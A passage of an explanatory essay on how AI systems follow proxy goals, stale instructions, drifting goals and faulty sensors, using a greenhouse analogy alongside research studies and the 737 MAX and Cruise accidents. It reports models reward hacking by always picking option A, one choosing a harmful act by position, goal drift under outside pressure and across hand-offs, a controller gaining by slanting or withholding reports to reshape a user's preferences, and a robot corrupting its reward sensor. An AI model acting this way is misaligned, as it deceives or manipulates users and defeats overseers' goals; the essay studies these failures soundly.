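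The agents' choices were still largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object one score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Such predictions could help a designer decide what to test, although so far they apply only to small mazes with a known list of shapes and colours.

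### The same tie in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) recreated the coin problem with language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models by rewarding correct answers. In the biased version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn all of them either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

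When the options were shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It chose A 94% of the time. Other models, including the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 family, kept high accuracy after the same biased training. Size alone did not determine the outcome. All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the experiment does not show how those systems would respond.

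Some models could still solve the problems, and worked out the right number in their written reasoning, but picked A anyway. The measured rate of this behavior depends heavily on the method of counting. For Qwen2.5-3B, a rule that looked for the correct final number counted 19% of answers, while a second language model acting as judge counted 66%. Both rates are well above those for the same model trained on shuffled options, which were 0% and about 6%.

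The habit also carried over to questions unlike those in training. The researchers gave one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a choice between a harmful act and honest work, and sampled its answer 50 times with the options in each order. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This is a single prompt, but swapping the order shows that the model chose by position rather than content.

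In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that would fail. They first taught a small model to answer in one of two roles, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only questions labelled A.

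Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The training had made the model answer nearly every time as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B, but it had not removed any knowledge. The result shows that training can improve performance in one setting and ruin it in another where the task is the same. Because the researchers planted both roles, the result does not show how often this happens on its own.

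### What wider training repairs

The natural remedy is to vary the environment during training until following the proxy no longer earns high reward. A little variation may not be enough, although the CoinRun results suggest it is. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and β the share after deployment. Let C be the loss that following the proxy can cause in such a level, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1. In practice, training stops with average reward slightly below the best possible, say within ε of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the 2025 study of proxy goals introduced earlier, proves that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy comes within ε of the best average in training, follows the proxy perfectly after deployment, and loses more than βC on the true goal.

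For example, suppose 1% of training levels separate the goals, every level after deployment does, training gets within 0.01 of the best average, and C is 0.8. A policy can then score about 99% as well as the best one in training and still lose more than 0.8 after deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may find a better one.

The same study measured how much variation was needed in three mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in one corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. With domain randomisation, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mix, the agents in the corner and key mazes followed the proxy until it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of levels. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore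 does not apply to every environment.

Choosing training levels deliberately can work better than drawing them at random. In regret-based training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels until the mouse learns to look for cheese. The strongest version worked at every non-zero share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it was given the best possible score for each level, which designers seldom know. In the key maze, a version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary randomisation.

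The adversary also can't prevent the failure if it can only replay existing levels and the cheese is in the corner in all of them. An adversary that edits levels could prevent it, but only if somebody had already made the cheese's position adjustable. Even then, the method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere, which is doubtful if the designer never thought about them.

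Correcting a system after a fault appears can work, but it is less reliable than it looks because broad training later may not undo the effects of earlier narrow training. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 further training steps with the answers shuffled. Some returned almost to normal, but others kept a preference for answer A. In two of its training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of general knowledge questions. A model can therefore seem repaired on the kind of question used to repair it and remain biased on others. Brown and Young saw a related effect in their mazes, where preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

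### Features that nobody varied

Designers can separate features without testing every combination of them. Twenty features with two values each make over a million combinations, but if a designer sets each feature by an independent coin flip, any two will differ in about half of the tests. The difficulty is in listing the features to vary. Randomising the outside weather, the crop and the fuel price would not have separated air temperature from leaf temperature, because the old glass kept the two together in every test.

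Shah and colleagues call such conditions "fixed" features, and there are always many of them. Their hypothetical example is an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" earned the same approval. A designer in 2019 could have varied the restaurants, friends and times of day without thinking to vary whether eating out was safe.

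Even the length of a test can be a fixed feature. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't do this, because it had experienced a world without monsters. The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew that episode length mattered.

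Some features, such as the date, can't be varied in training without faking them. Barzdukas and colleagues built a second model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027. As before, the researchers had planted the weakness, and a designer who knew about it could have relabelled the tasks. In a real system, later situations may differ in a feature that nobody can yet imitate, such as a new kind of glass. One response is inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

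## What happens when people want something new and the system keeps its old instructions?

Suppose a shop postpones its order for seedlings by three weeks. The grower now wants them to grow more slowly, at 15°C, but her greenhouse controller keeps the temperature at 20°C. That setting was right for the original delivery date, but it will leave the seedlings overgrown by the new one.

Only the grower's goal has changed. All five factors that Wibowo and colleagues use to classify distributional shifts are the same as before, including the reward, because the controller's scoring rule still favours 20°C. A monitor that looks for unusual data would therefore find none.

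Telling the two kinds of change apart also helps in deciding which records to trust. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by reading a record of past events instead of by further training. If the environment's dynamics change, the record misleads the agent about the effects of its actions. If the reward changes, the agent has to reinterpret the feedback. After the shop's call, the controller's log is still useful for predicting how fast the house cools at night, but it is a poor guide to which nights went well. Old records can become useful again if the earlier conditions return.

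People may revise an instruction ("make it 15°C") or withdraw it ("forget the humidity limit"). An instruction may also become outdated without anyone saying so, as when a grower asks for extra heat until Friday's delivery but the van comes on Wednesday.

### How an old instruction outlives its replacement

Even a revision that reaches the system may not be enough, because settings derived from the old instruction can remain in place. From the 20°C set-point, the controller correctly calculated that the heater must start at 4 a.m. and that an alarm should sound below 18°C. If the grower lowers the set-point below 18°C but changes nothing else, the heater still starts at 4 a.m., and the alarm sounds whenever the house reaches the temperature she asked for. She may well turn the heat back up to silence it.

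*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in a web agent, a language model that operates websites by clicking and typing. A user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university. After the agent had entered a starting point and requested a route, the user added that the trip would start somewhere else, at Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent answered about the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and made the site recalculate the route before answering.

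The example comes from InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request to be incomplete, mistaken or too specific, and wrote a later message correcting it. The researchers checked both by hand. The message arrives when the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took on the original request alone, and the agent succeeds only if it meets the final request.

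When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, reached about 23%. Most successes came in the first ten actions, so a message that arrived near an agent's action limit could leave too few actions to finish. When the message corrected a mistake, agents that never received it almost always failed, while Opus's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions. A message that withdrew a detail made less difference. Agents often succeeded without it, and those that received it mainly finished sooner.

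In a separate test, success rose with the number of messages, and Opus went from 5% with none to 42% with three. Each message contained information that the task required, so this doesn't mean that interruptions help agents. Zou and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three messages than with two, but the difference is a single task out of 165.

InterruptBench is a fairly easy test because its interruptions never invalidate work already done, whereas a grower who changes crops halfway through the season may have to throw plants away. It also mainly compares agents that receive the update with agents that never do, so it doesn't show how many tasks Opus would have completed if the user had asked correctly at the start.

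### Measuring the cost of a changed mind

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, make that comparison. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, starts with tasks that already have a marking method, such as writing code, solving a maths problem or querying a database, and splits each one into separate requirements. A second language model plays a user who adds, deletes and replaces requirements over a conversation. If G is the current set of requirements, replacing g with g′ gives

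(G \ {g}) ∪ {g′},

which removes the old requirement and puts in the new one. An agent that only adds what it hears ends up with both.

The user later replaces some of the early values, such as the programming language. The user also imposes constraints and later withdraws them. Zhang and colleagues kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the score, so an agent that misses the withdrawal scores lower. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the final requirements.

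The researchers gave eight models the same 125 tasks. In the clean condition, a model receives the final requirements in one message. In the easy condition, the conversation can contain one replaced value per requirement and one withdrawn constraint. The hard condition allows up to five of each, though the conversations usually contain fewer. The table shows the share of tasks that earned full marks.

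| Model | Clean | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 74 solved tasks to 23. The clean scores understate performance because 42 of the tasks ask for a summary or a description of a data table and are graded on a scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on those, but it solved 79 of the other 83 tasks in the clean condition and 33 in the hard one.

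Hard conversations are also longer, and length alone could explain the drop in score. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, then had the user repeatedly confirm that nothing had changed until the conversation was as long as one with revisions. The model's mean score, which includes partial marks, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the repeated confirmations and 0.469 with revisions, so length alone lowered the score by only 0.044.

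The remaining 0.265 can't all be attributed to old instructions. The control gave the model every requirement at once, whereas a conversation with revisions introduces them gradually, and a model may fail to combine them even if none has been replaced. On the school maths problems, the control and the conversations with revisions both scored 0.667.

Models can also fail in ways other than obeying withdrawn instructions. Zhang and colleagues inspected individual runs and found that agents often correctly left out deleted requirements. In tasks that call software tools, a common error was putting a replacement value in the wrong slot, as if the controller applied the new 15°C to the propagation bench instead of the main house. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this sort of failure binding drift, in which the goal and the thing it refers to are both present but the link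 between them is lost. It uses the term commitment drift when the goal is missing from what the model later reads. Repeating "15°C" would restore a missing goal, but it might not correct binding drift, because the controller could still apply the value to the propagation bench.

### Keeping a list of what still holds

Many agents already shorten their conversation history to save space. Zhang and colleagues tested two such systems with Qwen3.5-122B, and neither helped much. The model scored 0.367 without either system, 0.354 with one that keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with one that compacts the history in two stages. A summary can preserve both an old value and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which applies.

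Shortening can also remove instructions that still apply. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that a compression step chosen to keep task-relevant information will not necessarily preserve a safety constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. A grower's instruction in March never to open the vents during spraying could be gone by June if nobody sprayed in between.

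Zhang and colleagues' remedy, StateForge, uses a language model to update a list of active requirements after every user message. When the user replaces or withdraws a requirement, the model removes it and any conclusions that depended on it. In the greenhouse, changing the set-point would also cancel the 4 a.m. start and the 18°C alarm. The agent then receives the list just before the latest message.

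StateForge raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.030 to 0.171. With the true final requirements in place of the tracker's estimate, the score reached 0.549, so some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in that estimate. But the same model scored 0.778 when it received those requirements without the conversation, so most of the loss remains even with the correct requirements if the model can still read the old messages.

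It's also unclear whether StateForge works because it deletes old conclusions. In a later run, the researchers compared it with recaps of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text. One plain recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit could come simply from having a model review the conversation before answering.

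The scores are best compared within a single experiment. On conversations of medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B averages 0.367 in the StateForge comparison and 0.240 in the comparison of eight models. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why these differ, or how either relates to the 0.469 in the length test.

Another option is to train the model to update the requirements in its own reasoning. When the researchers did this with a smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, its score on revised conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on tasks without revisions fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

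For a user, the easiest protection may be to repeat the whole request. In 100 tasks where the agent used tools in a live simulation, such as arranging deliveries, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same and 0.594 when it was revised. When the user restated the final request at the end, it scored 0.720. The share of tasks completed in full was 19% in all three conditions, so the restatement only recovered partial credit. If the system has not yet acted on the conversation, the user can also start a new one with the final version of the request. This helps the grower less, because the heater schedule and the plants already reflect the old instruction.

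### When to stop and reconsider

In both benchmarks, the user announces every change. If an instruction becomes outdated and no one tells the system, it can find out only by checking whether its plan still makes sense, which takes time it could spend on the plan.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. *Introducing the Tileworld* had presented the original simulation and the hypothesis that an agent's best strategy for managing its reasoning depends largely on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how committed the agent was to its plan. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity.

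Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time rethinking plans that were still good. But cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they could abandon a hole that had disappeared or turn towards a new one.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as one step. A bold agent plans once and arrives at time 11. A cautious agent plans before each step and arrives at time 20. If the hole lasts until time 15, only the bold agent reaches it in time to score. If the hole disappears at time 4, the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans, while the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square.

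The grower's best review interval depends on the same balance between the effort of checking and the harm of being out of date. But Tileworld is simpler than the greenhouse in one respect, because its agent's goal is always to score points and the agent can detect that a hole has gone. The greenhouse controller could reconsider its plan every minute and still never detect that the shop had postponed the order.

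### Goal drift

A system that changes course readily may abandon a goal that still applies. Arike and colleagues measured this goal drift in their trading simulation with four models from 2024, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the most possible). When the models were told simply to maximise profits but were pressed to lower emissions through stakeholder messages and news stories, they ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goals were reversed, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

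That stronger wording was not enough when a model had to change course. In another test, models were told to build up profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the worse the models were at returning to their main goal, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly even after 64 steps. The models that failed drifted from their main goal, but they were also following a stale instruction, since they kept acting on a temporary order after it had expired.

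Models were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares but failed to sell many of the wrong ones it already held. Its portfolio therefore still partly reflected the old goal, as the heater schedule still reflected the old set-point.

Models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which suggests that they don't drift mainly because the instruction is far back in the text. When the models' earlier replies were replaced with random text instead, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

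Newer models do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o-mini, the only one also tested in the earlier study. When the other models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, although both had resisted the pressure on their own. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A test that starts every agent without a history of drift could therefore miss drift that spreads when agents hand work to each other.

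A subgoal can also displace the overall goal without outside pressure. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that finds the actress it needs to answer a question, then runs three more searches on the same film. They trained a second model to watch such agents and intervene. With about one intervention per task, it raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 points for an untrained supervisor. But the trained supervisor judges progress against the task as stated, so if the statement were out of date, it would presumably steer an agent that had adapted correctly back to the old goal.

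### Telling adaptation from drift

Two tests by Menon and colleagues show how similar the right and wrong responses can look. In the first, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers edited its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, to ask for low emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. In the second test, the system prompt asked for profit, and the user message immediately after it asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user.

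Buying low-emission shares was correct in the first test and an error in the second. The tests differed in who asked for the change and whether that person had the authority to make it. By the same logic, a text asking for 15°C is an update if it comes from the grower and pressure if it comes from her neighbour. An investigator needs a record of authorised instructions as well as the temperature log to tell adaptation from drift.

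If a controller changes its target only on the grower's orders, nobody else can persuade it to change, but the target will be out of date whenever she forgets to update it. If the controller instead infers what she now wants, it can keep up with her, but other people can mislead it. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when the messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which are also good reasons for a legitimate change.

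A low drift score doesn't prove good conduct either. In Menon and colleagues' hospital simulation, the model was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. A model that gave them priority regardless of insurance counted as drifting. That is a fair measure of obedience, but many people would say that this choice served the purpose of the task better than following the instructions would have.

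The system can also change without anyone announcing it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, and that its objectives may shift under operational pressure. Where tests can't settle how it will behave, they propose giving the remaining uncertainty defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. Instructions could have both too. If the grower's "20°C" instruction lapsed after a month unless she renewed it, the system would no longer treat her silence as consent.

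### When the system changes what people want

So far the grower has changed her mind for her own reasons. A controller that also sends her reports could change it for her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this situation formally. It replaces the single reward function of an ordinary decision model with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same step from state s to state s′ can score well under one θ and badly under another, and the system's actions can affect which θ the person comes to hold. The paper shows that when preferences can change like this, existing alignment techniques may systematically reward a system for influencing them in questionable ways.

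In a two-season example with invented scores, a grower starts out wanting a warm greenhouse. The controller can send her an even-handed report or one that dwells on the fuel bill. With the even-handed report, she still wants a warm greenhouse in the second season and gets one both times, scoring it at 6 each season. With the slanted report, she gets a warm greenhouse in the first season and then comes to prefer a cool, cheap one, which is easier to provide. She scores the cool greenhouse at 9, although it would score 3 by her old preference. By her new preference, the warm first season would score only 4.

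| Preference used for scoring | Even-handed report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| The one she started with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| The one she holds in each season | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| The one she ends with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

If her earlier preference determines the score, the controller has no reason to slant the report. But suppose the report on fuel was accurate, and she had never realised how much the warm house cost her. The scores would be the same, so the controller would do best by keeping her ignorant of the cost. Serving her first preference for ever would also guarantee a stale objective, because nothing she learned could change it.

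The grower's later preference is better informed, because after two seasons she knows more than she did as a beginner. But the controller influences that preference. People can come to approve of many things once they are used to them, so a system that aims at their final approval does best by steering them towards whatever is easiest to provide.

Scoring each season by the preference she holds at the time gives the slanted report its biggest advantage, 15 against 12, because the controller gains by making her easier to please. This way of scoring still seems the most respectful, since it never overrules her.

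Another way to count her current preference is to judge the whole future by what she wants today. At the start this gives 12 against 9, so the controller sends the even-handed report. If she changes her mind anyway, it follows her new preference from then on. But before she does, the controller has a reason to stop her, because a second season in a cool house loses three points by today's preference, and hiding an accurate fuel bill might prevent that loss.

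None of these rules takes into account how the grower came to change her mind, which is what most people would want to know. It seems acceptable to influence her with accurate information that she was free to ignore, but not with a report designed to wear her down, even if both lead to the same preference and the same scores. A designer could try to forbid influence altogether, but either reporting the fuel bill or leaving it out may change what she wants.

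## What if the system misreads its sensors or its situation?

Suppose the grower wants 20°C, the crop needs 20°C, and the dial is set to 20°C. The plants can still be cold, because the controller acts on its sensor's reading, which may differ from the air temperature.

### A thermometer that drifts

Let r be the set-point, T the true air temperature and m the reading. If the thermometer reads b degrees too high, then m = T + b.

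The simplest controller sets the heater's power in proportion to the error it measures, r − m. It always settles slightly below the target, because a greenhouse in winter needs constant heat and this controller supplies none when the error is zero. Engineers therefore add integral action, which bases the power on the running total of past errors. Each minute the power u changes by

Δu = K(r − m),

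where K determines how strongly the controller reacts. The power stops changing only when m = r. Provided that the heater is strong enough and the loop is stable, the true temperature therefore settles at

T = r − b.

If the bias grows by 0.1°C a week, it changes by about 0.00001°C a minute, so the controller can easily keep up. The last column of the table assumes that it is 8°C outside and that the house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures.

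| Week | Temperature in the log | True temperature | Heating power, compared with week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0°C | 20.0°C | 100% |
| 10 | 20.0°C | 19.0°C | 92% |
| 20 | 20.0°C | 18.0°C | 83% |

The controller can't detect the sensor fault from its error signal. That signal is r − T − b, where r is the setpoint, T is the true temperature and b is the sensor's bias. Both T and b are unknown, and integral action drives the signal to zero whatever the bias is. A house at 20°C with an accurate thermometer produces the same temperature log as a house at 18°C with one that reads two degrees high. A more responsive controller would only hold the wrong temperature more precisely, and averaging many readings would reduce random errors but not a consistent bias.

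If the grower's weekly loss is the square of the temperature error, her total loss follows the same cubic formula as for a neglected set-point and reaches about 27 after 20 weeks. But reviewing the set-point no longer helps, because she can check it every six weeks and correctly conclude that 20°C is right while the crop keeps getting colder.

### When the reward itself may be wrong

A system that learns from rewards has the same problem if something distorts the reward before the system receives it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it show the maximum.

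Their model adds one element to the usual description of an environment. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In most states, the corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but when the robot is in the shower, it turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, R̂, but its regret is measured in true reward. The model also covers misspecification, such as a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The two faults are mathematically alike but need different repairs, since the robot needs a new sensor and the boat a new scoring rule.

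Everitt and colleagues first prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward Ṙ(s) becomes 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and if its true reward averages 0.9 a step in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. The robot cannot determine from the rewards it observes whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

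The theorem is unsurprising, because it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. A second result is more troubling, because it holds even when only two states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and high true rewards are plentiful. In some such worlds, an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret close to 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 25 such states, that is 0.96. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

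### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. Suppose a camera in the greenhouse scores how healthy the leaves look, but its lens fogs up every damp night and makes every leaf look perfect. The controller then receives top scores on damp nights and never receives a score that contradicts them.

If the grower takes some plants to the packing shed each week and scores them there, the controller learns about damp nights from a place where damp can't affect the scoring. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. An agent in state s observes a pair, (s′, R̂_s(s′)), where s′ may be a different state and R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as observed from s. They assume that any corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about.

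If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of s′ by observing it either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where a majority of the observations must be correct. When q = 1, observations from three states are always enough. Two are enough if they agree, since at most one can be wrong, but if they disagree the agent can't tell which is correct. If the agent can observe every state's reward in one of these two ways, the average regret of the evidence-based agent that failed before shrinks towards zero.

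Everitt and colleagues think an agent is unlikely to meet these conditions by watching a supervisor act, because the supervisor's actions mostly give information about nearby states. Stories, which can describe any situation, and occasional careful evaluations by a person look more promising. They expect combining sources to be safest.

The guarantee covers faults in sensing but not a grader's own mistakes. If the grower wrongly thinks pale leaves are healthy, she will score them too highly in both the shed and the greenhouse.

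Their experiments tested a different remedy, for agents that have no second viewpoint. A quantiliser explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If only a few of the high-scoring states are corrupt, it will probably pick a good one. The test grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard method, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, while its softmax version chooses more randomly. The table gives average rewards per step, and the last column covers three thresholds.

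| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Softmax, true | Quantiliser, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.049 to 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.504 to 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.666 to 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and its observed reward of 0.92 looked excellent, as the greenhouse log does. The quantiliser did far better when there were several goals, though its results varied widely between runs because an unlucky choice could leave it on the corrupt tile.

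With one goal, the quantiliser did worse than its definition implies. No tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) should leave the same two tiles to choose from and give an average of about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. They also say the quantiliser is too inefficient for practical use in its present form.

Two of their assumptions, which they list as open questions, matter for the greenhouse. The first is that the corruption stays the same over time, whereas an ageing thermometer gets steadily worse. The second is that the agent always knows which state it is in.

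Later work separates faults that this model combines. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a change in what an agent observes from a change in its reward. They also describe Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark that disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment. The learning methods tested on it showed substantial weaknesses. But none of the studies they selected for comparison tested a change in how the agent observes its environment. Wibowo and colleagues also leave open how to tell from unusual data which component changed, as a grower with cold plants needs to do.

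### One bad sensor on an aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much damage a sensor error can do when a powerful automatic function depends on the sensor. According to Aviation Today (2020), Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down, improving the aircraft's handling in steep turns as it approached a stall. MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A stall occurs when that angle is too large.

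The objective was reasonable, but the input could be wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) warned in a directive that one erroneously high sensor reading could make the flight controls push the nose down repeatedly. The software would then be correcting a dangerously high angle that existed only in the sensor's output.

Indonesian investigators found that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, relied on a single sensor that gave wrong information on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. All 189 people on board died, and five months later a similar malfunction on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157.

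The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one and did not check its readings against the other's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. The sensor was not the sole cause of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

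The first official response, a 2018 directive, gave crews procedures for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moves) but did not require software changes. Two years later, the FAA replaced it with a directive that did. MCAS now needs readings from both sensors, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes a new alert that warns pilots when the two disagree. The FAA also listed MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as safety issues. Both determine how much harm a false reading can do before somebody intervenes.

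### A front collision recorded as a side collision

Context errors, in which a system misjudges its situation, don't require a faulty sensor, although poor coverage by the sensors makes them more likely.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet.

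The car was carrying out a standard manoeuvre. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision, often by pulling the car out of traffic. After some types of collision, including this one, the car should have stayed where it was.

The software had misclassified the collision. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, traced the error in a root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software inferred where an impact occurred from the positions of tracked objects just before it. But the pedestrian was low on the ground, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side collision and selected the less cautious response.

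A second false conclusion, that the car's location was an unacceptable place to stop, also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map contained an error that led to this conclusion. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The software didn't need to recognise the object as a person, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user.

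The car should have established where the pedestrian was before moving. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car's recent information was enough to suggest that it might have hit someone and then lost track of her, and that it should have waited for a remote operator's approval. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

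Testing would have been unlikely to reveal this fault by chance. Cruise estimated that the faulty software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have a 1% to 10% chance of including one.

### A stopped school bus and a car that thought it was in the way

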